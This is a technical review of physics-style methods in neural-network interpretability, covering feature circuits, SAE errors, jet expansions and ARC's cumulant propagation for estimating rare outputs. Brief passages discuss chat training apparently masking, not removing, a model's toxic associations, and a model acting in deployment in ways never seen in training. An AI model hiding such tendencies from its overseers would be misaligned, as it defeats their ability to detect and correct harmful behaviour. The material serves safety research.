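$$E=\ln H_V+\frac1{H_V}\sum_{s=1}^{V}\frac{\ln s}{s},\qquad H_V=\sum_{s=1}^V\frac1s .$$

This gives 3.7 for 100 tokens and 6.6 for 10,000, compared with 4.6 and 9.2 if all tokens were equally common.

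In a collection of film reviews, token frequencies came closer to Zipf's law as the number of merges increased. Berman and Stapleton then trained GPT-2 models on the reviews with different numbers of merges and measured the entropy of the models' predictions. At about 100 merges, where tokens are close to single characters, the formula gave roughly three times the measured entropy. With many merges, it closely matched the measurement. Attention between neighbouring tokens also weakened as merges increased, which Berman and Stapleton take as a sign that the tokens become closer to independent.

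These results have a simpler explanation than a flow between scales. The formula ignores the context that the model uses, so it should overestimate the entropy wherever context helps. Context helps a lot between letters, since "u" nearly always follows "q". Merging turns such predictable pairs into single tokens, which leaves less for the model to predict from context. Rare tokens may add to the effect, because a model trained only on film reviews sees few examples of each. Zipf's law is also weak evidence of linguistic structure, because random typing follows a similar law. Berman and Stapleton quote an earlier result that the exponent for an alphabet of $V$ letters is $\ln(V+1)/\ln V$, which is 1.01 for 26 letters.

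Unlike a renormalization step, merging discards nothing, because one can always split a token back into its characters. Developers choose the number of merges before training, so by the standard that Greenspan and colleagues apply to SAE size, that number would be a control parameter, not a scale the network has learned.

Berman and Stapleton present the link to renormalization as an analogy. Their question came from a physics theorem about how a quantity related to entropy changes under coarse-graining, but their measurements rely on word counts and standard information theory. They do not derive how any coupling in a network would change with the number of merges.

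## Series expansions of feature interactions in trained networks

*Renormalization Redux* also proposes an approach that is closer to everyday interpretability because it starts from the features of a trained model. The features would be the interacting objects, and each route from input to output through a sequence of features would be a diagram. Greenspan and Vaintrob suggest that many of these routes are noise and that renormalization could cancel them, leaving an effective theory of the rest. These diagrams would describe one model with fixed weights, whereas diagrams for wide networks average over random weights.

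### The number of routes

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so information can pass through a layer or skip it. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. If a route passes through one head or none at every layer, there are 13 options per layer and

$$13^{12} \approx 2.3\times10^{13}$$

routes. Each layer also contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. A route can use it or skip it, which raises the number to about $10^{17}$, before anyone has split the heads and MLPs into features.

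In a linear network, the output is exactly the sum over routes. With two blocks that multiply their input by $A_1$ and $A_2$,

$$(1+A_2)(1+A_1)\,x = x + A_1x + A_2x + A_2A_1x ,$$

and $L$ blocks give $2^L$ routes. Suppose that there are 12 blocks and each multiplies by the same number $a$. For $a=0.01$, the routes through at most two blocks add up to 1.1266 times the input, and the exact factor is 1.1268. For $a=-0.5$, the same routes give 11.5, and the exact factor is 0.0002. In the second case the contributions have a total magnitude of about 130 and almost completely cancel, so keeping only the short routes gives a meaningless answer.

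Small routes can matter too if there are enough of them. If each of the $2.3\times10^{13}$ routes contributed one millionth with an independent random sign, their sum would typically be about 5 in magnitude. If the signs were all the same, it would be 23 million. An analyst therefore has to know how small routes add up before discarding them, and can't assume that their contributions are independent, because routes that share heads are not.

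When physicists discard contributions, they adjust the couplings of what remains to compensate, as in the earlier example of integrating out $y$. A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* pointed out that interpretability has no counterpart to this step, and gave the example of causal scrubbing, which tests a proposed circuit by replacing the activations that should not matter with activations from other inputs. Causal scrubbing resembles a Taylor expansion, but it has no parameters to absorb the effect of the omitted parts.

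### Layers that split exactly into pairs

For one kind of layer, the expansion in features is exact and short. In a bilinear layer, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$, and applies no further nonlinear function. Let $w=(1,1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$, and let the input be a sum of two features with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ and directions $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Then

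$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x) = (z_1+1.4z_2)(z_1-0.2z_2) = z_1^2+1.2\,z_1z_2-0.28\,z_2^2 .$$

The coefficient 1.2 is the coupling between the two features. At strength 1, the first feature alone produces an output of 1, and the second alone produces −0.28. Together they produce 1.92, of which 1.2 comes from the interaction.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, give the general formula. An output feature reads the neurons with weights $u_n$, and its strength before any threshold is $\sum_{ij}c_{ij}z_iz_j$, with

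$$c_{ij}=\frac12\sum_n u_n\big[(w_n\cdot d_i)(v_n\cdot d_j)+(w_n\cdot d_j)(v_n\cdot d_i)\big].$$

The input directions $d_i$ can come from an SAE trained on the layer's input, and the weights $u_n$ from the encoder of an SAE trained on its output. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, but if only 64 features are active on an input, at most 2,080 terms contribute, including each feature's pairing with itself.

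If no dictionary is available, one can use the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix for a chosen output. In the example, the output in the original coordinates is $x_1^2-x_2^2$, so the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes and there is no cross term. The same neuron therefore has an interaction of 1.2 in the dictionary basis but none in the eigenvector basis.

Pearce and colleagues applied the eigenvector method to small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy on MNIST by about 0.01 per cent. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom part. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In a language model, they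 used the method to find a small circuit that reverses the expected sentiment of the next word after "not".

The method requires an architecture that few developers use, although switching to it seems to have little effect on performance. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. Stacked bilinear layers are harder to analyze because two in sequence produce interactions among up to four features, and twelve among up to 4,096, even without attention.

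An ordinary MLP produces interactions "typically of all orders" in a single layer, as *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) points out. For example, a neuron that applies the tanh function to the sum of two features computes

$$\tanh(z_1+z_2) = (z_1+z_2)-\tfrac13(z_1+z_2)^3+\tfrac2{15}(z_1+z_2)^5-\dots$$

and the cubic term alone contains the interactions $z_1^2z_2$ and $z_1z_2^2$. At $z_1=z_2=0.25$, the three terms give 0.4625, and the exact value is 0.4621. At $z_1=z_2=1$, they give 3.6 instead of 0.96, and further terms make the answer worse because the series converges only when $|z_1+z_2|$ is below $\pi/2$.

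### Taylor series with a remainder

One can also expand around the contributions instead of around zero. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for whole blocks of a trained network. A jet is a truncated Taylor series, treated as a function of the point it is expanded around. When a block receives a sum of contributions, Chen and colleagues expand the block around each one and take a weighted average of the results. They keep the difference between this average and the block's true output as an explicit remainder.

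Suppose two earlier blocks contribute 1 and 0.5 to a tanh unit, so the true output is tanh 1.5 = 0.905. With equal weights, the expansions give the following.

| Order | Around 1 | Around 0.5 | Average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.462 | 0.612 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.972 | 1.249 | 1.110 | −0.205 |
| 2 | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.791 | 0.848 | 0.057 |

At order 0, each term depends on only one contribution, so the expansion assigns a definite part of the output to each route but leaves a third of the output unexplained. Higher orders add interactions between the contributions, and the unexplained remainder can grow from one order to the next.

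The weights are free, so one can choose them to make the remainder small. At order 3, putting all the weight on the first expansion leaves a remainder of 0.0006. But this removes the expansion around the second contribution, even though the network has not changed. A small remainder therefore does not guarantee that the expansion divides the output between routes in a meaningful way.

Applied block by block, the procedure rewrites a network with $L$ blocks as $2^L$ routes plus a remainder. Chen and colleagues stress that the expansion isn't unique and that the remainder need not vanish at high order. They say the size of the remainder has to be measured case by case, and they describe the expansion as a way to rewrite a network's computation rather than approximate it.

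Their experiments covered models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama and OLMo families. One version of the method generalises the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to an intermediate residual stream to show what the model would predict at that point. Across 100 sentences, the expansion's next-token scores had high cosine similarities with the true scores, often close to 1, though the results varied with the model and the order of the expansion. Cosine similarity does not detect errors in the scores' overall size.

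Another version needs no input text, because a route that avoids attention depends only on the current token. Chen and colleagues could therefore evaluate such a route for every token in the vocabulary and list the bigrams (pairs of tokens) it promotes. In OLMo-7B, for example, the route through one MLP promoted adding "-ing" to the current token. As a check, they disabled components and measured the scores for the tokens those components were supposed to promote. The scores fell every time, but the drops for four attention heads ranged from 0.157 to 0.0001, so some of these heads had almost no effect.

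They also followed OLMo-7B through 555,000 training steps. The training loss improved little after the first 50,000, but the model's strongest bigrams kept moving steadily towards their final form. Training Llama-2-7B to be a chat assistant reduced its score on a standard toxicity test from 21.25 to 0, but the total probability of toxic bigrams barely changed, from 0.0345 to 0.0338. Given prompts that strongly invited toxic text, the two models produced it at similar rates, 88 and 84 per cent. This fits the idea that the chat training hid the model's toxic associations without removing them. The bigrams aren't enough to establish this, because they leave out every route through attention, where training may have made larger changes.

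Jet expansions show that one can write a real language model as a sum over routes and learn something from individual routes. But the routes run through whole blocks and heads rather than features, and no small parameter orders the terms. The method also doesn't use the remainder to correct the terms it keeps, whereas renormalization would.

### Feature diagrams for particular prompts

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model, and wrote each activation as a sum of SAE features plus an error term. They then drew the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are these features and errors.

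To find the important nodes, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". A node's effect is the change in this preference when the node takes the value it has on the other prompt. Measuring this separately for every node would be slow, so they estimated it from gradients, in the simplest version using the first-order term of a Taylor series. They estimated the effects along connections between nodes similarly, and kept only the nodes and connections whose estimated effects exceeded chosen thresholds.

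The strength of a connection corresponds to a coupling, but it depends on the prompt. In the bilinear example, let the output be $z_1^2+1.2z_1z_2-0.28z_2^2$ with both features at strength 1. Its derivative with respect to $z_2$ is 0.64, so to first order, switching off the second feature lowers the output by 0.64, while the true drop is 0.92. If the first feature is absent, the derivative becomes −0.56, so the connection changes sign even though the coefficients 1.2 and −0.28 stay the same. A feature circuit therefore shows how the network responds near particular inputs, whereas an action would have to contain fixed couplings that predict all these responses. Marks and colleagues reduce the error in the first-order estimate by averaging the gradient over ten points between the feature's on and off values, which in this example gives an estimate of 0.95.

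For subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The SAE errors made up only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, but removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the uninterpreted part of the diagram carried information the task required. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined in detail had 86 nodes and accounted for 21 per cent of the performance.

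Such circuits can still be useful. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person inspected its circuit and removed the features that seemed to concern gender. Its accuracy on balanced data rose from 62 to 88.5 per cent, and retraining raised it to 93 per cent. This is causal evidence that the removed features did what their labels suggested, at least in this classifier.

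Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, describe a model's computation on a single prompt. The method replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and holds the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. Each feature then has an exactly linear effect on the input to later features, and the graph uses this effect as the coupling between them. Error nodes contain the difference between the real MLP outputs and those of the substitute. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

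All these diagrams take more compute to calculate when the dictionary is larger. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that SAE features are too numerous for intervention-based methods to be practical, and uses sparse regression to find the connections instead.

### Treating the remainder as noise

When Marks and colleagues test a circuit, they hold everything outside it at its average value. In the simplest version of Vaintrob's proposal, an analyst would instead fit a Gaussian to the remainder $\varepsilon$. He describes this as assuming that the remainder has no regularity beyond correlations.

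The correlations can greatly affect the error in an observable. Suppose that the remainder has two components, each with variance 1. The reconstruction error is 2 whether or not they are correlated. But if their correlation is 0.9, an observable that depends on their sum has an error variance of 3.8, and one that depends on their difference has an error variance of 0.2. An analyst could use a Gaussian fit to the remainder to identify which observables have small errors.

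Vaintrob's analogy with impurities in a semiconductor suggests where the background would come from. In a perfect crystal, the regular arrangement of atoms produces collective excitations such as phonons, which are quantised vibrations of the whole lattice. Physicists could in principle calculate the couplings in the effective theory of these excitations from the atoms, but obtaining them from a few measurements is much easier. In a network, highly regular structure in the data could correspond to the crystal. The impurities would be a few "messy discrete local circuits", and Vaintrob gives a diagram by Marks and colleagues as an example.

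The commenter who raised the tiger example asked whether this relies on trained networks keeping much of the uniformity of their random starting point. In a tiger, almost every cell would count as an impurity. Vaintrob replied that he and Greenspan hope to go beyond uniformity rather than assume it, and that physicists have a good record of doing so in solids, though "not on the level of tigers".

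This answers the objection that the method treats all parts alike, but the method still works only if most circuits act as a uniform background on any one prompt. That is plausible because only a few features are active at a time. However, nobody has identified such a background in a language model, whereas physicists knew the structure of the crystal before they studied its impurities.

Measurements of SAE error partly test the noise assumption. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of many SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Linear functions of the original activation predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in its squared length.

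The second result is hard to reconcile with Gaussian noise. If the activation and the error were jointly Gaussian and the error averaged zero, the covariance between the activation and the squared length of the error would be a third-order cumulant. Those vanish for a Gaussian, so a linear prediction would explain nothing. Missing features, by contrast, would produce exactly this pattern. Suppose the error consists of two perpendicular features, one with strength 2 or 0 and the other with strength 1 or 0. Its squared length is then

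$$|\varepsilon|^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2 = 2z_1+z_2,$$

because $z_1^2=2z_1$ when $z_1$ is 0 or 2. Engels and colleagues conclude that much of the error consists of features the SAE has not yet learned.

Larger SAEs learn more of these features, and the linearly predictable part of the error shrinks. In the middle layers, the part that is not linearly predictable stayed roughly constant over several increases in dictionary size, with the number of active features held fixed. This part would be the natural candidate for Vaintrob's noise, since he expects a nearly Gaussian remainder only after an interpretation has captured everything that helps the model generalise.

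Engels and colleagues suspect, however, that this constant part comes mostly from the SAE, which estimates the strengths of its features imperfectly. Their model of activations includes a dense component that might be Gaussian, but simulations suggest that this component would mostly appear in the predictable part. If they are right, a Gaussian fitted to the constant part would describe the SAE's errors more than the network's background. A better procedure for choosing the strengths reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the constant part almost unchanged, so its origin remains uncertain.

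The constant part of the error also harms the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues restored either part of the error to the model's activations, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. New SAEs trained separately on each part left slightly less variance unexplained for the predictable part (54 per cent) than for the constant part (59 per cent), and the features from the predictable part were somewhat easier to interpret.

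Errors are also concentrated on particular tokens, and large SAEs mostly have large errors on the same tokens as small ones. A single Gaussian can't describe noise whose variance changes with the context. If half of the tokens have an error variance of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the pooled distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0.75 even if the error on each token is exactly Gaussian. The covariance could be allowed to depend on the context, but then the theory would have to explain how it does.

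Some evidence supports the part of the proposal about correlations. Engels and colleagues cite a finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that the gap disappears if the random changes point along the difference between two real activations. Noise with realistic correlations therefore reproduces the average damage well, even though the errors contain structure that a Gaussian would miss. But the average damage is a poor guide to rare inputs. If the remainder contains a signal of size 1 on one input in ten thousand, that value would be a 100-standard-deviation event under a Gaussian with the same variance.

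### Couplings depend on the dictionary

The interactions in a feature diagram also depend on which features the analyst uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique, complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. It compared GPT-2 SAEs whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Others duplicated what was already there and helped only when they replaced similar features.

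A second SAE, trained on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one, expressed each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones and explained 55 per cent of the directions' variance. The direction for "Einstein", for example, split into components for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

Another of their examples shows how this affects couplings. A small SAE might represent coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape, while a large one has nine, including "blue square". If a later neuron responds only to blue squares, its response is an interaction, $z_{\text{blue}}z_{\text{square}}$, in the small dictionary but a single feature, $z_{\text{blue square}}$, in the large one. The sparsity penalty again favours the combined feature, so making a dictionary sparser can replace interactions with new features.

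Physicists can change variables in a field theory without changing its predictions. Likewise, the bilinear neuron's output is 1.92 in either of its two descriptions. Problems arise when an analyst drops small terms, because a term that is small with one dictionary may be large with another, and the two shortened theories will then make different predictions.

SAEs with the same dictionary size can still learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, they shared only 30 per cent. Many features found by only one SAE had good explanations, so another run may not find a feature even if it is interpretable. An older SAE design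 with a different sparsity penalty gave more consistent results.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging account of the disagreement. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They required only that the output directions be similar, which is a weaker condition than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features appeared in nearly all runs or in almost none, and the average reappearance rate was about 75 per cent. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many of them to compensate for their lower activity.

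The unstable features also occupied a similar subspace in every run, and different SAEs apparently learned different directions within it. An effective theory could therefore use stable features as individual variables and describe the unstable subspace by its covariance, which does not depend on which directions an SAE learned. This would resemble Vaintrob's picture of a few circuits on a background, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not measure interactions or test whether the subspace behaves like noise. They also found that further training moved some stable features towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

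None of these works constructs an effective theory whose fields are the SAE features of a trained language model, and *Renormalization Redux* mentions such a theory only as a hope. The theory would start from a probability distribution for the feature strengths over the model's inputs. For 16,384 features, the action would have 134 million possible quadratic coefficients and about 700 billion couplings between three different features, so someone would have to explain why most of them are negligible. The theory would also need a rule for changing the remaining couplings whenever a feature is removed. The formula of Pearce and colleagues comes closest, since it gives exact couplings between SAE features, but it covers only a single bilinear layer and does not include such a rule.

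## Propagating cumulants instead of sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, uses the same expansion around a Gaussian for a different purpose. It wants an algorithm that takes a network's weights and estimates the network's average output, or the probability of a rare output, without running the network. The averages are over inputs, with the weights held fixed. Nobody has to understand the calculation, so ARC needs no dictionary of features and works with neurons directly.

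### A default for unknown correlations

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied how mathematicians make good guesses about quantities they cannot calculate. If nothing is known about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default guess is $\langle XY\rangle = \langle X\rangle\langle Y\rangle$. For example, a number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so $x$ and $x+2$ should both be prime with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$. New arguments can change the guess. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Together, all known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. For $x$ and $x+1$, the default guess fails completely because one of them is always even.

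Cumulants extend this presumption to more than two variables. A joint cumulant is zero whenever some of its variables are independent of the rest, so setting an unknown cumulant to zero amounts to presuming independence. Cumulant propagation tracks the neurons' means, covariances and higher cumulants layer by layer, up to a chosen order $K$, and sets those above $K$ to zero until there is a reason not to.

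Christiano and colleagues introduced the method for circuits made of additions and multiplications. They also wanted a faster version that would track only selected correlations, but it can give impossible answers. Suppose that $x$, $y$ and $z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the algorithm tracks the correlations of 0.9 between $x$ and $y$ and between $y$ and $z$. If it sets the untracked correlation between $x$ and $z$ to zero, it finds

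$$\langle (x-y+z)^2\rangle = 3-1.8-1.8+0 = -0.6 ,$$

a negative average for a square.

### One layer at a time

Each layer requires two steps. The first, multiplying by the weights, is exact because a neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The input's mean is the same weighted sum of those outputs' means. Its variance is the sum of their covariances, each multiplied by two weights, and its $r$th cumulant is the sum of their $r$th-order cumulants, each multiplied by $r$ weights.

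The nonlinear function requires an approximation. Let $x$ be nearly Gaussian, with mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$. Its density is approximately

$$p(x)\approx\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[1+\frac{\kappa}{24}\,(x^4-6x^2+3)\right].$$

To find the mean of $\max(0,x)$, multiply by $x$ and integrate over positive $x$. The three terms of the polynomial contribute 8, −12 and 3 in units of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which add up to −1, so

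$$\langle\max(0,x)\rangle\approx 0.399\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{24}\right).$$

The correction is about −0.001 at $\kappa=0.06$, the excess kurtosis found earlier for a linear network of width 100. A small skewness would not change the result to first order.

The corrections are larger in a very narrow network. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons receive standard normal inputs with correlation 0.6, and a third ReLU neuron receives the difference between their outputs. The table gives estimates of the third neuron's mean output.

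| What the estimate includes | Mean output |
|---|---|
| variances only | 0.329 |
| variances and the covariance | 0.227 |
| also the fourth cumulant of the difference | 0.206 |
| exact value | 0.178 |

Each additional cumulant improves the estimate, but the last estimate is still 16 per cent too high. The difference is exactly zero whenever both inputs are negative, which happens 35 per cent of the time, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. In a wide layer, each neuron sums hundreds of contributions, so its distribution is much closer to Gaussian.

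### Counting and summing the terms

The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses diagrams to calculate how these cumulants change under a nonlinear function. Each diagram has one dot for each neuron in the desired cumulant. A dot can have any number of line-ends, and the diagram divides all the line-ends into groups. A dot with $k$ line-ends contributes the function's $k$th Hermite coefficient divided by $k!$. For a smooth function, this coefficient is the average of the function's $k$th derivative over a Gaussian with the neuron's mean and variance. Each group contributes the joint cumulant of the neurons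 whose line-ends it contains. As in field theory, only connected diagrams count. No group can consist of just one or two line-ends from the same dot, because the Hermite coefficients already include the effect of such groups.

The ReLU correction above is one such diagram. It has a single dot with four line-ends in one group, and it contributes $\frac1{24}\times(-0.399)\times\kappa$. If the inputs are exactly Gaussian, only groups of two remain, and these are the lines of an ordinary Feynman diagram. For two ReLU neurons whose standard normal inputs have correlation $\rho$, the diagrams with one, two and four lines between the dots give

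$$\text{Cov}=\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\dots$$

Two different neurons in a random network of width 256 typically have a correlation of about 0.06, so the first term accounts for 98 per cent of their covariance. For a neuron paired with itself, $\rho=1$, and the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. This error does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such variances directly from the Gaussian approximation and treat repeated neurons in higher cumulants similarly. For odd $K$, they also track one number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. When they removed both changes, the error stopped falling with width.

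The diagrams are essentially those of the cluster expansion in statistical physics, and physicists had already used a closely related method. Wu and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Fischer, Helias and others, who propagated means and covariances through networks and used them to train small models on data such as MNIST. The ARC team extended the method to arbitrary order for wide random networks and analysed its error.

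### The standard of sampling

The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. With $N$ samples, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly miss it.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how knowledge of a network's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Roughly three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which multiply to give the catastrophe's probability of $10^{-18}$. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

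ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, it proposes that there is an estimator $G$ that can do as well as sampling on any network of that kind, if it also receives a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be no longer than a constant multiple of the number of weights. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator must meet three conditions:

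1. It takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its expected squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, which is what $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples would achieve.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

An explanation could meet the numerical conditions by simply stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The estimator has to predict the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, with

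$$\big\langle\,(G(c)-\langle M(c,x)\rangle_x)^2\,\big\rangle_c\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\big\langle\text{Var}_x\,M(c,x)\big\rangle_c ,$$

where $M$ is the network's output. One explanation must therefore serve for many questions. Another version of the principle requires that finding the explanation takes no more than a constant multiple of the time spent on training.

Sampling is sometimes hard to beat. For example, a network's output might depend on only ten bits of its input and be effectively random across the 1,024 combinations. A mechanistic estimator with time to check only 512 of them would do slightly better than sampling. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

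"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, although ARC has strong opinions about particular cases. Suppose the default estimate for a network with $n$ input bits is zero, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that the estimator checks. A sampling method would estimate the average output as 1. Without further structural information, a mechanistic estimator should give $100/2^n$, because nothing justifies generalising to the unchecked inputs. The principle is therefore partly a numerical test and partly a judgement about what kind of reasoning is allowed.

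### Results on random networks

By late 2025, ARC had reported mechanistic algorithms that match sampling on several random problems, including the volume of an intersection of random half-spaces. The 2026 paper applies cumulant propagation to fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that, for polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, the expected squared error falls as $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the width, so doubling the width at $K=3$ should reduce this error eightfold. Their best algorithm needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a small enough squared error $\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling.

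Their experiments covered ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers and orders $K$ from 1 to 4. They compared each estimate with the average over about 17 billion samples. At width 256 and an equal number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight hidden layers, they were less accurate than sampling at $K=4$. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads sample points more evenly than random sampling, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10. Results were similar for the smooth functions GELU and tanh.

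Depth is a problem here, as it is in the expansion in one over the width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for $L$ hidden layers the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, and the measured errors roughly follow this curve for deeper networks. If the error scales this way, doubling the depth at $K=4$ multiplies it by 16, while the error of sampling stays the same. In narrow networks, raising $K$ can make the estimate worse. A commenter on Eric Neyman's forum post of *Competing with sampling* points out that many of the series involved are asymptotic and never converge, which becomes a problem at high accuracy. Depth remained an obstacle in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge 2026, a public contest to which Henry (2026) submitted *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, an AI-assisted attempt to keep the method stable in deeper networks.

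In the comparison at equal compute, Wu and colleagues also don't count redundant operations that their current code performs but an efficient implementation would avoid. Measured by running time, their method still beats sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often does worse in deeper ones.

### Rare outputs

ARC is mainly interested in rare events, because a model may do something in deployment that never occurred during training. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. (This is Gabriel Wu; Wilson Wu led the 2026 paper.) The methods estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction when the input tokens came independently from a specified distribution, such as Python code or Spanish text. The target tokens had probabilities between $10^{-9}$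 and $10^{-5}$, which Wu and Hilton measured with 4.3 billion samples, but each method could call the model only 65,536 times.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an event occurs in 10 per cent of the new samples, and each such input is 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution, its original probability is $0.1\times10^{-5}=10^{-6}$. One uses gradients to favour tokens that help produce the event, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter in combination.

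The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations and don't need an input that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each activation before the final decoding step into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The simpler method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

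Both versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition and the simple Gaussian method. The Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The version of importance sampling that treats positions separately did best on the smaller models, and the random-walk version did best on the larger ones. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, so these results do not show how accurate the raw estimates were.

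*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Treating them as independent can therefore bias the estimate. Suppose one part is a standard normal number $a$ and the other is $a^2-1$. They are uncorrelated, but if the target requires both $a>3$ and $a^2-1>8$, the second condition holds whenever the first does. The true probability is 0.00135, while multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.0000036.

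Wu and Hilton still favour further work on extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the event. Nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. In practice, training a model against an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them. An extrapolation method could reduce the probability of an event even if no search has found an example of it.

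Higher cumulants matter much more for such events than for averages. An excess kurtosis of 0.06, as in the linear network of width 100, changes the mean of a ReLU neuron by only 0.25 per cent, but it makes values beyond four standard deviations over 50 per cent more likely. At six standard deviations, the first-order correction for this kurtosis is three times the Gaussian probability itself, so the truncated series is no longer reliable.

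Wu and colleagues tested this on random networks of width 256 by replacing the last ReLU with a detector for values above 3. Their estimate with $K=3$ used about as many operations as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30 per cent for probabilities of about two in a million, roughly 100 times too small to detect with that many samples. It remained the best method down to about two in a hundred million. Estimating the third cumulant from samples instead of calculating it from the weights was less accurate, and leaving it out was worse still. For the smallest probabilities, no method was much better than always estimating zero.

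### What training changes

Dropping high-order cumulants is safe in a wide random network because they are small, but training can make particular ones large. An algorithm that stops at $K=3$ would entirely miss the earlier rule that makes one pixel the product of three others. ARC does not expect plain cumulant propagation to work even when training changes only the last layer of a network with one hidden layer. For that case, it proposes supplying the important coefficients as part of the explanation. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but no complete solution.

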